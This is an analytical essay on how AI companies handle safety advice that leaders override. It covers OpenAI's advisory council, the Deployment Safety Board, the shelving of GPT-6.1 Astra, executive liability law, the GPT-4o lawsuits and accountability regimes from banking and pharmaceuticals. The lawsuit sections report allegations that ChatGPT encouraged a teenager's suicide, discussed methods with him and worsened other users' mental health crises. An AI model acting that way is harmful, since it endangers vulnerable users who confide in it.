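The Wall Street Journal reported in March 2026 that the council had unanimously opposed the plan at a briefing in January. The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode* relays the newspaper's account. The members argued that erotic chats could make users emotionally dependent on ChatGPT and that minors would get around the age limits. One member, referring to users who had killed themselves after forming intense bonds with ChatGPT, warned that OpenAI risked creating a "sexy suicide coach". The Decoder's article mentions both a unanimous vote and unanimous pushback, so it is unclear whether the council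 formally voted.

OpenAI had already told the council that it would go ahead despite its members' concerns. Altman had also publicly committed himself three months before the briefing, which surprised his own staff. The members were therefore asking him to take back a promise, and a chief executive is less likely to agree to that than to a delay before any announcement.

In early March 2026, OpenAI postponed the launch of adult mode indefinitely, but said it was still coming. The company explained that it wanted to work on other products first, and that internal concerns and technical problems had contributed to the decision.

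One problem was that OpenAI's age detection system had at times classified about 12% of minors as adults. ChatGPT had about 100 million underage users a week, so at that error rate some 12 million of them could have got access without trying to evade the system. This supports the council's conclusion about minors, though not quite for the reason its members gave. But OpenAI's engineers could have found the errors without advice, so the postponement is weak evidence that the council changed Altman's mind. In March 2026 OpenAI still planned to override the council but had not yet done so.

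### Launches that skipped the Deployment Safety Board

OpenAI and Microsoft, one of its largest investors, had a joint Deployment Safety Board that reviewed models before release. In 2026, two former OpenAI employees testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI about launches that bypassed the safety board or were intended to bypass it.

Rosie Campbell worked on AI safety at OpenAI until the end of 2024. She testified that Microsoft had made a version of GPT-4 available in India through its Bing search engine before the board had evaluated it, according to TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*. She did not think the model was a huge risk, but she thought the company needed reliable habits before its models became more powerful. OpenAI's lawyers got her to concede that, in her "speculative opinion", OpenAI's approach to safety was better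 than that of Musk's company, xAI.

It is unclear who was responsible for the launch in India. TechCrunch describes it as Microsoft's deployment. Courthouse News' *AI safety gets spotlight in Musk OpenAI feud* describes a launch through Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI, and reports that Campbell considered it a failure by OpenAI to uphold its safety processes. When two companies share a review board, each can assume that the other has obtained the board's approval.

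Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, described what appears to be a separate episode in a sworn video deposition. She said Altman had told her that the legal department had cleared a new model to skip the safety board. *Under Threat of Perjury* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that she answered "no" when asked whether Altman had been telling the truth. Murati had checked with Jason Kwon, then OpenAI's top lawyer. Exame's *Ex-CTO da OpenAI diz em tribunal que Sam Altman mentiu* (2026) reports that she found Kwon's account did not match Altman's.

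Her testimony carries weight because lying under oath is a crime, but it is one person's account of private conversations, and she now runs a competing AI company. The accounts could also differ because of a misunderstanding, although her answer in the deposition suggests she didn't think so. OpenAI won the trial (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI Must Produce Testimony From Musk Case in Copyright Suits*, 2026), but that doesn't settle whether Altman misled her, because Musk's claim was that OpenAI had illegally abandoned its nonprofit mission.

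If a model skips review, the reviewers make no recommendation for a leader to override. A company could therefore truthfully report that its chief executive had never overruled the safety board, even if several models had never reached it. Skipping review would be harder to do unnoticed if only the safety board could exempt a model, and only in writing. Murati could then have looked for one document instead of comparing what two executives had told her.

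### GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026

OpenAI made a cautious decision when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. Neither the company, in a statement reported in CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* (2026), nor its head of safety systems, in remarks to the press, said what the Safety Advisory Group (SAG) recommended or whether it made a recommendation.

At least three sequences of events would fit what OpenAI has announced. The SAG may have recommended holding the model back, and the chief executive or a delegate may have agreed. The SAG may have considered the safeguards sufficient, and that officer may have overridden it to be more careful. Or the team that built the model may have withdrawn it after the internal tests, before anyone asked the SAG for advice.

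The first would be a success for advisory review if the model really was too dangerous to release. The second would support giving the decision to an officer who can be stricter than the committee. In the third, neither the committee nor the officer would have had much influence on the decision. Supporters of either arrangement should not count the decision as evidence for their side until OpenAI discloses who recommended what.

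### Which overrides become public

These cases became public for unusual reasons. Challenger's destruction led to a presidential investigation, and even then, according to the Online Ethics Center, McDonald alerted the commission to the teleconference. At Axon, the chief executive announced the plan himself and most of the board resigned. The Wall Street Journal obtained an account of the well-being council's confidential advice, and a competitor's lawsuit produced the testimony about the Deployment Safety Board.

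Outsiders are much less likely to hear about a leader who follows advice than one who overrides it. If a chief executive drops a plan after a private warning, the company has no product to justify and the advisers have no reason to complain. Overrides that turn out well also tend to stay private. Mulloy's six waivers of the launch restriction became widely known only because the flight after them ended in disaster. If Challenger had landed safely, the engineers' objection would probably have stayed internal, with the managers appearing to have been right.

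A calculation with invented numbers shows how large this publicity bias could be. Suppose an officer overrides the committee 100 times and is right 90 times. The public learns of half of the mistaken overrides but only 5% of the correct ones. On average, it hears of five mistakes and 4.5 correct decisions, so 53% of the known overrides are mistakes, compared with 10% of all overrides. An officer who is wrong 40% of the time would appear to be wrong 87% of the time. Nobody can correct for this bias without knowing how likely each kind of override is to become public.

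The bias also depends on whether the officer overrode advice to delay or advice to release, because wrongful releases are easier to detect than wrongful delays. Famous cases will therefore make officers look more reckless and committees more cautious than they are.

Confidentiality makes the sample even smaller. Friedman and colleagues had signed agreements not to disclose information about Axon's future products. They could write about the Taser drone because Axon had already made it public. Axon had agreed that a report on the board's decision would be published, so this vote might have become public anyway, but most advisers have no such promise.

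Employees may also fear for their jobs. Koch and two co-authors (2026) criticized OpenAI in an opinion article, *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, for firing three safety researchers two days after the company's president signed a White House accord on outside evaluation. OpenAI said the researchers had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". They dispute this, and one of them, Mikita Balesni, says the company told him it no longer trusted him because he talked too much to outside safety organizations. Koch and his co-authors support whistleblowers and were arguing against self-regulation, so their account is not neutral. Whoever is right, the firings give employees who know of an override another reason to keep quiet about it.

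Challenger proves that a warning can fail to reach the people in charge, and Axon proves that advisers who resign can at least delay a project, but neither case shows how common such events are. To estimate that, researchers would have to choose which decisions to study before knowing how they turned out. They could, for example, take every release that the SAG reviewed in 2026, but they would need access to OpenAI's internal records.

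## Who is liable after an override under company and injury law

A leader who overrides advisers may face resignations and bad publicity without owing anyone money. Liability requires a lawsuit, and a rejected warning can greatly strengthen an injured user's case but does little for shareholders who sue.

Suppose a developer is based in California and, like many US companies, incorporated in Delaware. Its advisory committee finds that a new model sometimes gives wrong doses for common medicines, and votes 5–2 against release. The chief executive reads the committee's report, decides that the errors are rare enough to accept, and releases the model. Forty users take a wrong dose and suffer serious harm. Damages and lost business cost the company $300 million.

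Delaware law governs disputes about how the chief executive and directors ran the company, because US courts apply the law of the state of incorporation to a company's internal affairs. California law would normally govern injury claims by users who live there. Prosecutors and regulators can act separately.

### Shareholders against the chief executive

The $300 million is the company's loss, so the right to recover it belongs to the company. If the board doesn't sue the chief executive, a shareholder can try to bring a derivative suit on the company's behalf, and any damages go to the company. The shareholder must usually first show that the directors could not judge the claim impartially, and many derivative suits fail at this stage.

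In *Gantler v. Stephens* (2009), the Delaware Supreme Court confirmed that officers owe their company the same duties of care and loyalty as directors. Shareholders of a bank holding company had accused its leaders of sabotaging a sale to protect their own jobs. The duty of care requires an officer to consider the important information reasonably available before deciding, and only gross negligence breaches it. The duty of loyalty requires the officer to act in good faith for the company's benefit.

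Under the business judgment rule, Delaware courts presume that the people who made a business decision informed themselves, acted in good faith and honestly believed that the decision served the company. Unless a shareholder rebuts this presumption, the court does not consider whether the decision was wise. Delaware courts developed the rule for directors and have said less about how fully it protects officers, but a court would probably give a chief executive similar leeway.

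Rejecting the committee's advice is therefore not in itself a breach. If it were, every advisory committee would in effect have a binding veto. A Delaware judge would ask whether the chief executive had read the committee's report and had an honest reason for disagreeing. The judge would not apply the earlier voting model, in which all but the most accurate officers should yield to a 5–2 majority. The same leeway protects a chief executive who holds back an AI model after the committee has voted to release it.

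The chief executive can lose this protection by deciding carelessly. In *Smith v. Van Gorkom* (1985), the Delaware Supreme Court found directors grossly negligent for approving the sale of their company after a two-hour meeting, without a valuation study and without reading the merger agreement. A chief executive who released the model without opening the committee's report would be in a similar position.

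OpenAI's operating company and Anthropic are both public benefit corporations. Their directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against a stated public benefit and the interests of people the company affects, which gives them more freedom to delay a profitable release. The 40 injured users can't sue over how the directors struck that balance, because under Delaware's statute only shareholders with a large enough stake can.

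### When an override becomes bad faith

Bad faith is worse than carelessness. In its 2006 decision on Walt Disney's payments to a departing president, the Delaware Supreme Court gave three examples: acting for a purpose other than the company's interests, intending to break the law, and consciously disregarding a known duty. The same override could fit any of them if the facts were different:

- The chief executive believes that the release will hurt the company but wants a bonus that depends on launching this quarter.
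- The chief executive knows that the release is illegal. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act requires large developers to comply with their own published safety frameworks, so knowingly releasing a model that fails the framework's standard could count.
- The chief executive knows that company rules require a review of the committee's report and deliberately skips it.

A chief executive who overrides the committee and then misleads the board by saying the committee approved the release is disloyal, even if the override itself was defensible.

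The difference between carelessness and bad faith affects who pays. After *Van Gorkom*, Delaware let companies adopt charter clauses that free directors from paying damages for breaching the duty of care. In 2022 it extended this option to senior officers, but only for claims that shareholders bring directly, not for claims by the company or on its behalf. Neither version covers bad faith or disloyalty.

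The $300 million claim belongs to the company, so the officers' clause would not protect the chief executive. If the chief executive and the directors had all been grossly negligent, only the chief executive would owe damages. This fits an arrangement in which one named person answers for the decision, but it leaves the directors with little financial reason to use their power to reverse that decision.

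### Directors who could have stopped the release

A shareholder who sues the directors would have to claim that they failed in their oversight. Under *Caremark*, a 1996 decision of Delaware's Court of Chancery, directors must make a good-faith effort to set up a system that alerts them to serious problems. They are liable only if they set up no system, or had one and consciously ignored what they learned from it. The judge called this possibly the hardest theory in company law to win on.

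*Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) showed that such a claim can at least survive a motion to dismiss. Ice cream from Blue Bell Creameries had caused a listeria outbreak that killed three people. According to the complaint, managers had received reports of contamination, but the board had no committee for food safety and no regular process for hearing about it. The Delaware Supreme Court let the case continue because food safety was critical to a company that made only ice cream. Model safety is presumably as critical to a company that sells only AI models.

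A board that gets a safety briefing before every launch has a reporting system, even if nobody has to tell it about overrides. The directors would therefore probably not be liable for failing to learn of the 5–2 vote. The law requires much less than the notice rule that would let directors use their powers in time.

The directors' position would worsen once reports of injured users arrived. Boeing's directors faced an oversight claim after two crashes of the 737 MAX killed 346 people. In 2021 the Court of Chancery allowed the claim to proceed, partly because the board had allegedly treated the first crash as a public relations problem. The case settled for $237.5 million.

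In January 2023 the same court held, in a case about sexual harassment at McDonald's, that officers also have oversight duties within their own areas of responsibility. An officer who sees a serious warning sign must deal with it or report it upward. A head of safety who learned that the model was poisoning users and kept quiet could be liable, even though someone else decided to release it. The shareholder would again have to prove bad faith. The court later dismissed the claims against McDonald's directors, who had responded once they knew of the problem.

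Delaware's company statute also protects directors who rely in good faith on reports from officers, employees or carefully chosen experts. If the chief executive tells the board that dosing errors are negligible, directors with no reason to doubt it are protected. Directors who have also read the committee's report are in a weaker position, though they may honestly find the chief executive more convincing. The statute doesn't require anyone to follow expert advice. It applies only to directors acting as directors, so a chief executive could not directly invoke it after releasing the model because the two members in the minority thought it was fine.

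### What injured users must prove against the company

The business judgment rule limits claims by the company and its shareholders. It does not limit the claims of strangers whom a product injures.

The 40 users would sue the company first, because it has the most money and is responsible for what its chief executive does on the job. To win a negligence claim, they must prove that the company failed to take reasonable care and that this caused their injuries. The committee's report would help them prove that the company knew about the dosing errors. If the report also proposed a fix, such as having the model decline questions about doses, it would help them prove that a safer design was available.

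Strict product liability doesn't require carelessness. Under California law, a design is defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect, or if the dangers of the design outweigh its benefits. The vote matters less here, because a product can fail either test even if all seven advisers approved it. A company can also be liable for not warning users about a danger it knew or could have known of at the time.

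These rules apply only if an AI model counts as a product. George Mason University's *Interactive AI Chatbot Liability* (2026) points out that classifying it as one would bring in a well-developed and sometimes severe body of law. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed product liability claims over the design of Character.AI's chatbot app to proceed, but that ruling does not bind California courts.

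### The chief executive's personal participation

Officers in California are liable for their company's wrongs if they personally took part in them, authorized them or directed them, but not merely because they hold the job.

*Frances T. v. Village Green Owners Association* (1986) applied this rule to the directors of a condominium association. After a burglary, a resident had installed extra lights outside her home. The directors ordered her to disconnect them, and an intruder attacked her that night. The California Supreme Court let her sue the directors individually for negligence. She had to show that they had directed the harmful conduct, or had failed to act on a hazard under their control that they knew or should have known about. She also had to prove that a reasonably prudent person who knew what they knew would have acted differently.

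The chief executive in the example ordered the release, so personal participation is easy to prove, and the dispute would be about prudence. Five specialists who objected in writing are strong evidence that a prudent person would have waited. The chief executive could respond that two other specialists disagreed, that the errors were rare, or that many people who can't easily see a doctor would benefit from the model. (It is less certain that strict liability, which developed for businesses that make and sell products, would reach an individual executive.)

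Directors who knew about the dosing errors and could have reversed the release might also be liable under the hazard part of the test. Directors who hadn't heard about the errors would have a much better defense.

Without a committee, the users would have to prove what the chief executive knew from test reports, emails and testimony. The committee's vote makes that knowledge much easier to prove. An advisory committee thus increases the officer's personal legal risk in releasing a model against advice, which should make the officer take warnings more seriously. It also gives an officer who is determined to release the model a reason to avoid being warned, for example by skipping the review.

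Injury law is one-sided because people who would have benefited from a model that the company held back generally have no claim against anyone. It therefore raises the officer's own estimate of *k*, the relative harm of a wrongful release. This is an improvement if the officer would otherwise ignore harm outside the company, but the estimate can end up too high.

### What a rejected warning does to punitive damages

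Compensatory damages pay for a victim's losses, and punitive damages may be added to punish the defendant. Section 3294 of California's Civil Code allows punitive damages if the victim proves oppression, fraud or malice by clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than for ordinary damages. Malice includes despicable conduct carried out "with a willful and conscious disregard of the rights or safety of others". A person can't consciously disregard a danger without knowing about it, so proof that the chief executive received the committee's warning would be key evidence.

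The best-known example is *Grimshaw v. Ford Motor Company* (1981), about a boy who was severely burned when a Ford Pinto's fuel tank caught fire after a collision. The evidence indicated that managers knew from crash tests that the tank was vulnerable and had decided against cheap fixes. The jury awarded $125 million in punitive damages, which the trial judge reduced to $3.5 million, and the appeals court upheld the reduced award.

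Knowing about a warning is not enough to justify punitive damages. In 2019 a California appeals court rejected them against a Johnson & Johnson subsidiary over its talcum powder, partly because scientists still disagreed about whether talc caused ovarian cancer. The 5–2 vote in the example could support a similar defense. A chief executive who questioned both sides, added a warning label and wrote down why the benefits seemed to outweigh the risks may have been wrong, but would not look malicious. It would look much worse if the executive had told the committee that the launch date was final whatever it found.

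Under Section 3294, a company's liability for punitive damages also depends on how high in the company the warning reached. A company owes punitive damages for an employee's malice only if an officer, director or "managing agent" committed, authorized or ratified the act, or knowingly kept on an employee who was a danger to others. The chief executive is an officer, so malice by the chief executive exposes the company as well. If a middle manager had withheld the committee's report, as managers at NASA's Marshall center withheld the O-ring objections from their superiors, the company might avoid punitive damages. This gives companies an incentive to keep bad news from senior executives.

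### When advisers owe a duty to users

The five members who opposed the release face little risk of liability, because the chief executive did not follow their advice and so it cannot have caused the injuries. The two who supported the release face more risk, but users would have to prove that these members owed them a duty of care, that they were careless, and that the chief executive would have waited if they had advised waiting.

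The leading case on an adviser's duty is *Snyder v. American Association of Blood Banks* (1996). William Snyder contracted HIV from a blood transfusion in 1984. The association set standards that most American blood banks followed, though it collected no blood itself, and it had opposed a screening test that would have excluded some infected donors. The New Jersey Supreme Court held that the association owed patients a duty of care because blood banks, hospitals and regulators relied on it, it had encouraged that reliance, and it could foresee that careless advice would harm patients.

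California courts have been more reluctant to find a duty. In *N.N.V. v. American Association of Blood Banks* (1999), an appeals court held that the same association owed no duty to a child who had contracted HIV from a transfusion in the same period. In *Artiglio v. Corning* (1998), the California Supreme Court rejected claims by women with breast implants against Dow Chemical, which had studied the safety of silicone for its affiliate Dow Corning, the manufacturer. California does recognize a duty when someone takes on a service they should know is necessary to protect others, but plaintiffs must show that the service was of that kind.

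How much influence the adviser had was central to *Snyder*. A committee that the chief executive often overrules is little like the blood banks' association. But if the chief executive always accepts its recommendations, the committee has much of the real authority, and its members would find it harder to argue that they only gave an opinion. Outside organizations that assess models may be most like the association, particularly if they publish their findings and encourage customers and regulators to trust them.

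In practice, injured users gain little by suing committee members who are ordinary employees, since the company is liable for their mistakes at work and can pay more. California's Labor Code also requires employers to cover the necessary losses employees incur in doing their jobs.

### Who pays in the end

A chief executive who is held liable may still pay nothing, because Delaware lets companies indemnify (reimburse) their officers and buy insurance for them. The rules depend on the type of claim.

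| What the chief executive owes | May the company pay it? | May an insurer pay it? |
|---|---|---|
| Legal fees while the case is open | Yes, but the officer must promise to repay them if it turns out that the company could not indemnify | Yes |
| Damages to injured users | Yes, if the officer acted in good faith and reasonably believed that the release was not against the company's interests | Yes for negligence, but California forbids coverage of willful harm |
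| Damages to the company in a derivative suit | No | Yes, within the policy's limits and exclusions |
| Punitive damages | Only if the officer passes the same good-faith test, which is hard after a finding of malice | Not under California law, but Delaware allows it |

The choice of state law can therefore decide who pays. In 2021 the Delaware Supreme Court applied Delaware law to an insurance policy for leaders of Dole Food, a Delaware company based in California, and allowed coverage even for fraud. Insurance for directors and officers commonly excludes bodily injury, however, so the 40 users' claims would more likely fall under the company's general liability policy.

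If the company and its insurers pay for everything short of bad faith, the threat of damages gives an honest but careless officer little reason to be more careful. But without that protection, a sensible person might refuse the job or hold back every model with a visible risk. Pay and job security may influence the officer more than liability does, which is one more reason for the board to examine an override promptly.

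### Written dissent as help and as evidence

A written record of who objected, and why, lets the officer distinguish a 4–3 vote from a 7–0 vote and respond to the objections. In the earlier voting model, knowing the margin made the officer more accurate.

The same record can also help a plaintiff. The 40 users' lawyers can demand it in discovery, the stage of a lawsuit in which each side must hand over relevant documents. A jury may hear the committee's report as proof that the chief executive was warned, even if the rules of evidence bar the lawyers from using it to prove that the warning was correct. Sending a copy to the company's lawyers would not make the report confidential, because attorney-client privilege protects requests for legal advice, not ordinary safety reviews.

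Since 2025, Delaware has mostly limited shareholders' pre-lawsuit inspections to formal records, such as board minutes and materials that directors received. Shareholders can therefore obtain a dissent that reaches the board much more easily than one that stays with the chief executive.

Lawyers may respond by advising the committee to give its opinion orally. Suppose, using invented figures, that 4 of 100 releases cause serious harm when nothing is in writing, and each harmful release costs the company $200 million. Written opinions prevent one of the four, but one of the other three is an override, and the written record adds $150 million in punitive damages. The company's total losses fall from $800 million to $750 million, so it should keep the record. If the punitive damages were more than $200 million, a company that cared only about its own money would prefer oral advice. The public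 would still be better off with the record, because preventing an accident avoids a real loss, whereas damages only move money from the company to the victims.

Oral advice also carries legal risk. A chief executive who had good reasons for an override will struggle to prove them years later if nobody wrote them down. Destroying a record once a lawsuit is likely is worse, because California law lets a jury infer that destroyed evidence was unfavorable. The chief executive's best protection is a short written reply to the dissent's main points, dated before the release.

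### The lawsuits over GPT-4o

Lawsuits against OpenAI over GPT-4o, released in May 2024, allege something close to the hypothetical override. Matthew and Maria Raine sued in August 2025, after their 16-year-old son, Adam, died by suicide that April. They claim that ChatGPT encouraged him and discussed methods with him. They amended the complaint on 22 October, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Relaxed Self-Harm Safeguards Before Suicide, Suit Says* (2025). Edelson PC's *First Amended Complaint* names three OpenAI entities, Sam Altman, ten unidentified employees and ten unidentified investors.

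The complaint alleges that Altman sped up GPT-4o's launch, "overruled safety team objections" and cut months of testing. It also alleges that some of the unnamed employees overrode recommendations to delay the launch, and that investors pressed for an early release. These allegations seem written with the personal participation rule in mind, because they describe things Altman did rather than the position he held. To prove them, the family would have to show who objected, what they objected to and whether Altman knew. The family also seeks punitive damages on Adam's behalf, through claims he could have brought himself.

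The original complaint alleged that Altman moved up the launch to compete with Google, and that this "made proper safety testing impossible", according to the Los Angeles Times (2025). The family's lawyer told TIME that OpenAI did a week of testing instead of months. The amended complaint quotes a statement that people at OpenAI had planned the launch party before knowing whether the model was safe, and an admission by the preparedness team that its testing was "squeezed". It also cites the resignations of two senior safety researchers within days of the launch.

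Even if all of this is accurate, it may not be enough. The preparedness team tests for catastrophic risks, which don't include self-harm by a single user, so a longer review by that team might have missed the problem that allegedly contributed to Adam's death. A warning helps a plaintiff most when it concerns the danger that caused the harm, as the committee's warning about doses does in the hypothetical case.

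Another allegation in the complaint relates more directly to the harm. The family's lawyers infer from OpenAI's later report on GPT-5 that the company had tested GPT-4o on self-harm mostly with single questions. GPT-4o scored 100% on instructions for self-harm in those tests but 73.5% when OpenAI later used longer conversations. This supports the claim that better testing was possible, but it doesn't prove that anyone at OpenAI knew of the weakness in May 2024. The family would need to prove that to get punitive damages based on the launch.

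The plaintiffs also challenge two changes to the Model Spec, OpenAI's rules for how its models should behave. Five days before the launch, OpenAI allegedly replaced a rule that ChatGPT should refuse to discuss self-harm with an instruction not to end such conversations. In February 2025 it allegedly removed self-harm from its list of prohibited content. TIME notes that the 2024 rules also barred the model from encouraging or enabling self-harm. Each change was a separate decision, so proof that Altman rushed the launch would not establish that he was responsible for either.

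Other plaintiffs make similar claims. Tech Justice Law Project's *Kristie Alice Carrier v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) alleges that Altman "personally overruled his safety team" and compressed months of testing into a week. Tech Justice Law Project's *Amended Complaint* (2025) in the case of Allan Brooks, who says ChatGPT drew him into a mental health crisis, accuses OpenAI and Altman of an "intentional decision to curtail safety testing". The Florida Attorney General, who sued in June 2026, alleges that Altman personally directed ChatGPT's design, safety policies and deployment.

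Eight more state attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, accusing it among other things of rushing out models with too little safety testing. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, found that these suits share lawyers and long identical passages. Many of the complaints may rest on the same few public statements, so their number is poor evidence that the account of the launch is true.

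OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused Adam's death. Thubron's *OpenAI blames teen's suicide on his "misuse" of ChatGPT* reports that the company blames misuse of the product in breach of its terms and argues that the complaint quotes his chats selectively. It also claims that he had told ChatGPT about suicidal thoughts that began years before he used it. The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, replied that Adam had used ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to act".

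In lawsuits over a 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI has argued that ChatGPT is not a product and that a chatbot is not liable for the criminal use of factual information (Field, 2026, *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*). The plaintiffs amended their claims, and in late November OpenAI again asked the court to dismiss them (Mathur-Ashton, 2026, *OpenAI Says Amended FSU Shooting Claims Still Fail*).

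These defenses could end a case before anyone examines what Altman was told. If ChatGPT did not cause a death, neither OpenAI nor Altman is liable for it. If ChatGPT is not a product, the strict liability claims fail, but a negligence claim against Altman could continue.

Edelson PC quotes an April 2025 interview in which Altman also defended OpenAI's approach. He pointed to the company's track record and said that it learns to build safe systems by releasing them while the stakes are relatively low. If a jury believed that he sincerely held this view, it would be less likely to find conscious disregard. But that would be a weak answer to evidence that he knew of a specific danger to teenagers and did nothing about it.

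The rulings so far have been mostly procedural. In February 2026 a California judge brought 12 of the cases together, including the Raines'. San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (2026) records that OpenAI and Altman supported this and that Matthew Raine opposed it. The judge also paused any challenge to the legal basis of the complaints until a coordinating judge took over. In August the coordinating judge, Ethan Schulman, approved a leadership team for the plaintiffs' lawyers, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026).

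In four of the cases, the plaintiffs also claim that OpenAI violated California's law against deliberately aiding or encouraging suicide, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). Under a doctrine called negligence per se, breaking a safety law can create a presumption of negligence. If this argument succeeded, the plaintiffs would have less need to prove that OpenAI's leaders had ignored internal warnings.

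In a separate federal case, the estate of Stein-Erik Soelberg, who killed his mother and himself, is suing OpenAI and Altman. Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can't pull plug on family's suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* reports that in April 2026 Judge Richard Seeborg let the suit continue alongside a state case over the mother's death, without deciding whether the estate's claims were true. None of these rulings settles whether an officer who rejects safety advice is personally liable to users. If the cases reach full discovery, the plaintiffs can demand OpenAI's records of what its safety staff recommended before the launch and who disagreed.

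## Laws that name one responsible person

The plaintiffs seeking to hold Sam Altman personally liable for the launch of GPT-4o have to reconstruct what he knew in May 2024. Some laws try to prevent such disputes by requiring an organization to name a responsible person in advance. These laws differ in how much power that person has over the decision and how easily the person can escape punishment if it goes wrong.

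### Senior managers at UK banks

After the 2008 financial crisis, a parliamentary commission in the UK complained that senior bankers had avoided blame by claiming ignorance or pointing to collective decisions. Parliament responded with the Senior Managers Regime, which has applied to banks since March 2016 and now covers most other financial firms. Two regulators enforce it: the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), a part of the Bank of England that oversees the safety of banks, and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which oversees how firms treat customers.

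A bank needs the regulators' approval for each senior manager. It must also write down what each one is responsible for and keep a map of how those responsibilities fit together. If the bank breaks a rule, the regulators can look up who was in charge of that part of the business. They can fine or ban that manager if they prove the manager failed to take reasonable steps to prevent the breach. An earlier version of the law would have made managers prove that they had taken such steps, but Parliament dropped that requirement in 2016 before it took effect.

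In the only case to test the rule on a software launch, the PRA asked whether the manager's conduct fell outside "the range of reasonable responses" for someone in that job. Under such a standard, a chief executive could override safety advisers without breaking the rule if a reasonable person with the same evidence might have done so too.

Senior managers whose decisions cause a bank to fail can be imprisoned for up to seven years under a separate criminal offense. Prosecutors must prove that the manager knew of the risk and that the manager's conduct fell far below what could reasonably be expected. They do not appear to have convicted anyone of this offense.

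Fines are also rare. In 2018 the regulators fined Jes Staley, then chief executive of Barclays, £642,430 for trying to identify a whistleblower. But they fined him under a conduct rule that also applies to ordinary bank staff. Macfarlanes' *PRA takes enforcement action under the Senior Managers Certification Regime* reports that the FCA had 47 open investigations into senior managers in April 2022. A year later the PRA fined a former executive of TSB, a UK retail bank. According to Linklaters' *PRA takes the UK's first enforcement action*, this was the first penalty under the conduct rules written specifically for senior managers, which were then seven years old.

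### TSB's computer migration

TSB had about 5.2 million customers and ran on computers belonging to its former owner, Lloyds. Its new owner, the Spanish bank Sabadell, wanted to move it to a version of Sabadell's own system. TSB's chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, was responsible for the move and for TSB's dealings with SABIS, the Sabadell subsidiary that was building and would operate the new system. He had run the Spanish arm of SABIS before joining TSB.

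The Prudential Regulation Authority's *Final Notice* (2023) to Abarca describes what was in effect a release decision. TSB first planned to switch systems in November 2017. When testing fell behind, Abarca was instrumental in postponing the switch. Almost a month before finishing its new plan, the bank announced that it would switch in early 2018. The plan included 15 principles for keeping the switch safe, and in January 2018 the bank's risk staff warned that switching in April would mean departing from three of them.

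TSB received more than 40 reports from outside consultants, and its risk staff and internal auditors each gave an opinion on going ahead. On 18 April the board received a 972-page memo that recommended the switch and included signed statements from the bank's executives that their departments were ready. The statements were identical except for an extra paragraph in Abarca's, where he wrote that SABIS had confirmed it would be ready and that he was "satisfied that this confirmation can be relied upon".

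The confirmation was a letter dated 5 April, and much of it was a forecast. Some tests were unfinished. One of SABIS's four critical suppliers had not yet confirmed that it was ready, and most of the confirmations from the others came with caveats. Abarca did not check whether SABIS had questioned its suppliers, and the board never received the letter. The last tests finished on 17 April, so he could have asked for an updated letter before the board met the next day.

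TSB switched systems over the weekend of 20–22 April, with practically no way to reverse the move. The customer data moved correctly, but online, mobile and telephone banking failed, and all 550 branches had problems. The disruption affected 1.9 million customers and lasted until December. Financial Planning Today's *PRA fines TSB's ex-information head for IT failings* reports that TSB paid customers £32.7 million in redress and that the two regulators fined the bank £48.65 million.

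The PRA based Abarca's fine on his pay of £777,357 in the tax year before the failure. It set the fine at 15% of that, or £116,600, to reflect the seriousness of the breach, then reduced it by 30% because he settled early. He paid £81,620, about 10.5% of that year's pay. The PRA did not find that he had been dishonest or reckless.

The PRA punished Abarca for vouching for a supplier without enough checking, although the board made the final decision and he had not overridden anyone. The closest equivalent at an AI developer would be a fine for a head of safety who told the chief executive that a contractor's safeguards worked after reading only the contractor's letter. The regime can therefore hold people accountable for their advice as well as their decisions, which gives both advisers and decision-makers a reason to check carefully. It also gives them a reason to produce more documents,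 but TSB had 972 pages and still relied on one unchecked claim.

### The person who certifies each batch of medicine

A 2001 directive requires each drug manufacturer in the European Union to employ at least one Qualified Person, typically a pharmacist or chemist with experience in drug manufacturing. This person has more power over a release than Abarca had. The company cannot sell a batch of medicine until the Qualified Person certifies in a register that the company made and checked it in line with the law and the drug's marketing authorization.

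The Qualified Person's veto is binding, so the chief executive cannot lawfully sell a batch that the Qualified Person refuses to certify. The company could, however, look for another Qualified Person who is willing to sign.

The directive contains no general defense for a Qualified Person who took reasonable steps. It leaves discipline to member states, which can suspend a Qualified Person as soon as proceedings begin. But Qualified Persons do not have to repeat every test themselves, because EU manufacturing rules let them rely on supplier audits and on written confirmations from colleagues at other sites if they have good grounds to trust the underlying quality system. It is hard to tell how often authorities punish Qualified Persons, because the EU's public database lists failed inspections by site rather than by person.

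Certification works well for medicines partly because regulators approve a specification in advance, so the Qualified Person mostly compares a batch with a known standard. AI developers have no such specification for "safe enough". A similar official could still certify narrower facts, such as whether the company had completed every required test on the exact version it planned to release. The chief executive would then decide whether the remaining risk was acceptable, but could not release an unreviewed model.

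### Executives who did not know

Under the responsible corporate officer doctrine, US food and drug law can hold executives criminally liable for violations they neither took part in nor knew about. The doctrine began with *United States v. Dotterweich* (1943), in which the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of the general manager of a small Buffalo company that had shipped mislabeled and substandard drugs. The court held, 5–4, that the law applied to anyone with "a responsible share" in the transaction. It put the risk on people who could at least find out about the problem, because consumers could not protect themselves.

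*United States v. Park* (1975) applied the doctrine to a much larger company. John Park was president of Acme Markets, a grocery chain with about 36,000 employees. The FDA had warned him about rats in a Baltimore warehouse, and he had relied on subordinates to deal with them. A later inspection found rodents still there. The Supreme Court upheld his conviction because he had the authority to prevent or correct the violation and had failed to do so. His fine was $250. An officer's main defense is that he or she was powerless to prevent the violation. If the officer produces evidence of this, prosecutors must disprove it beyond a reasonable doubt.

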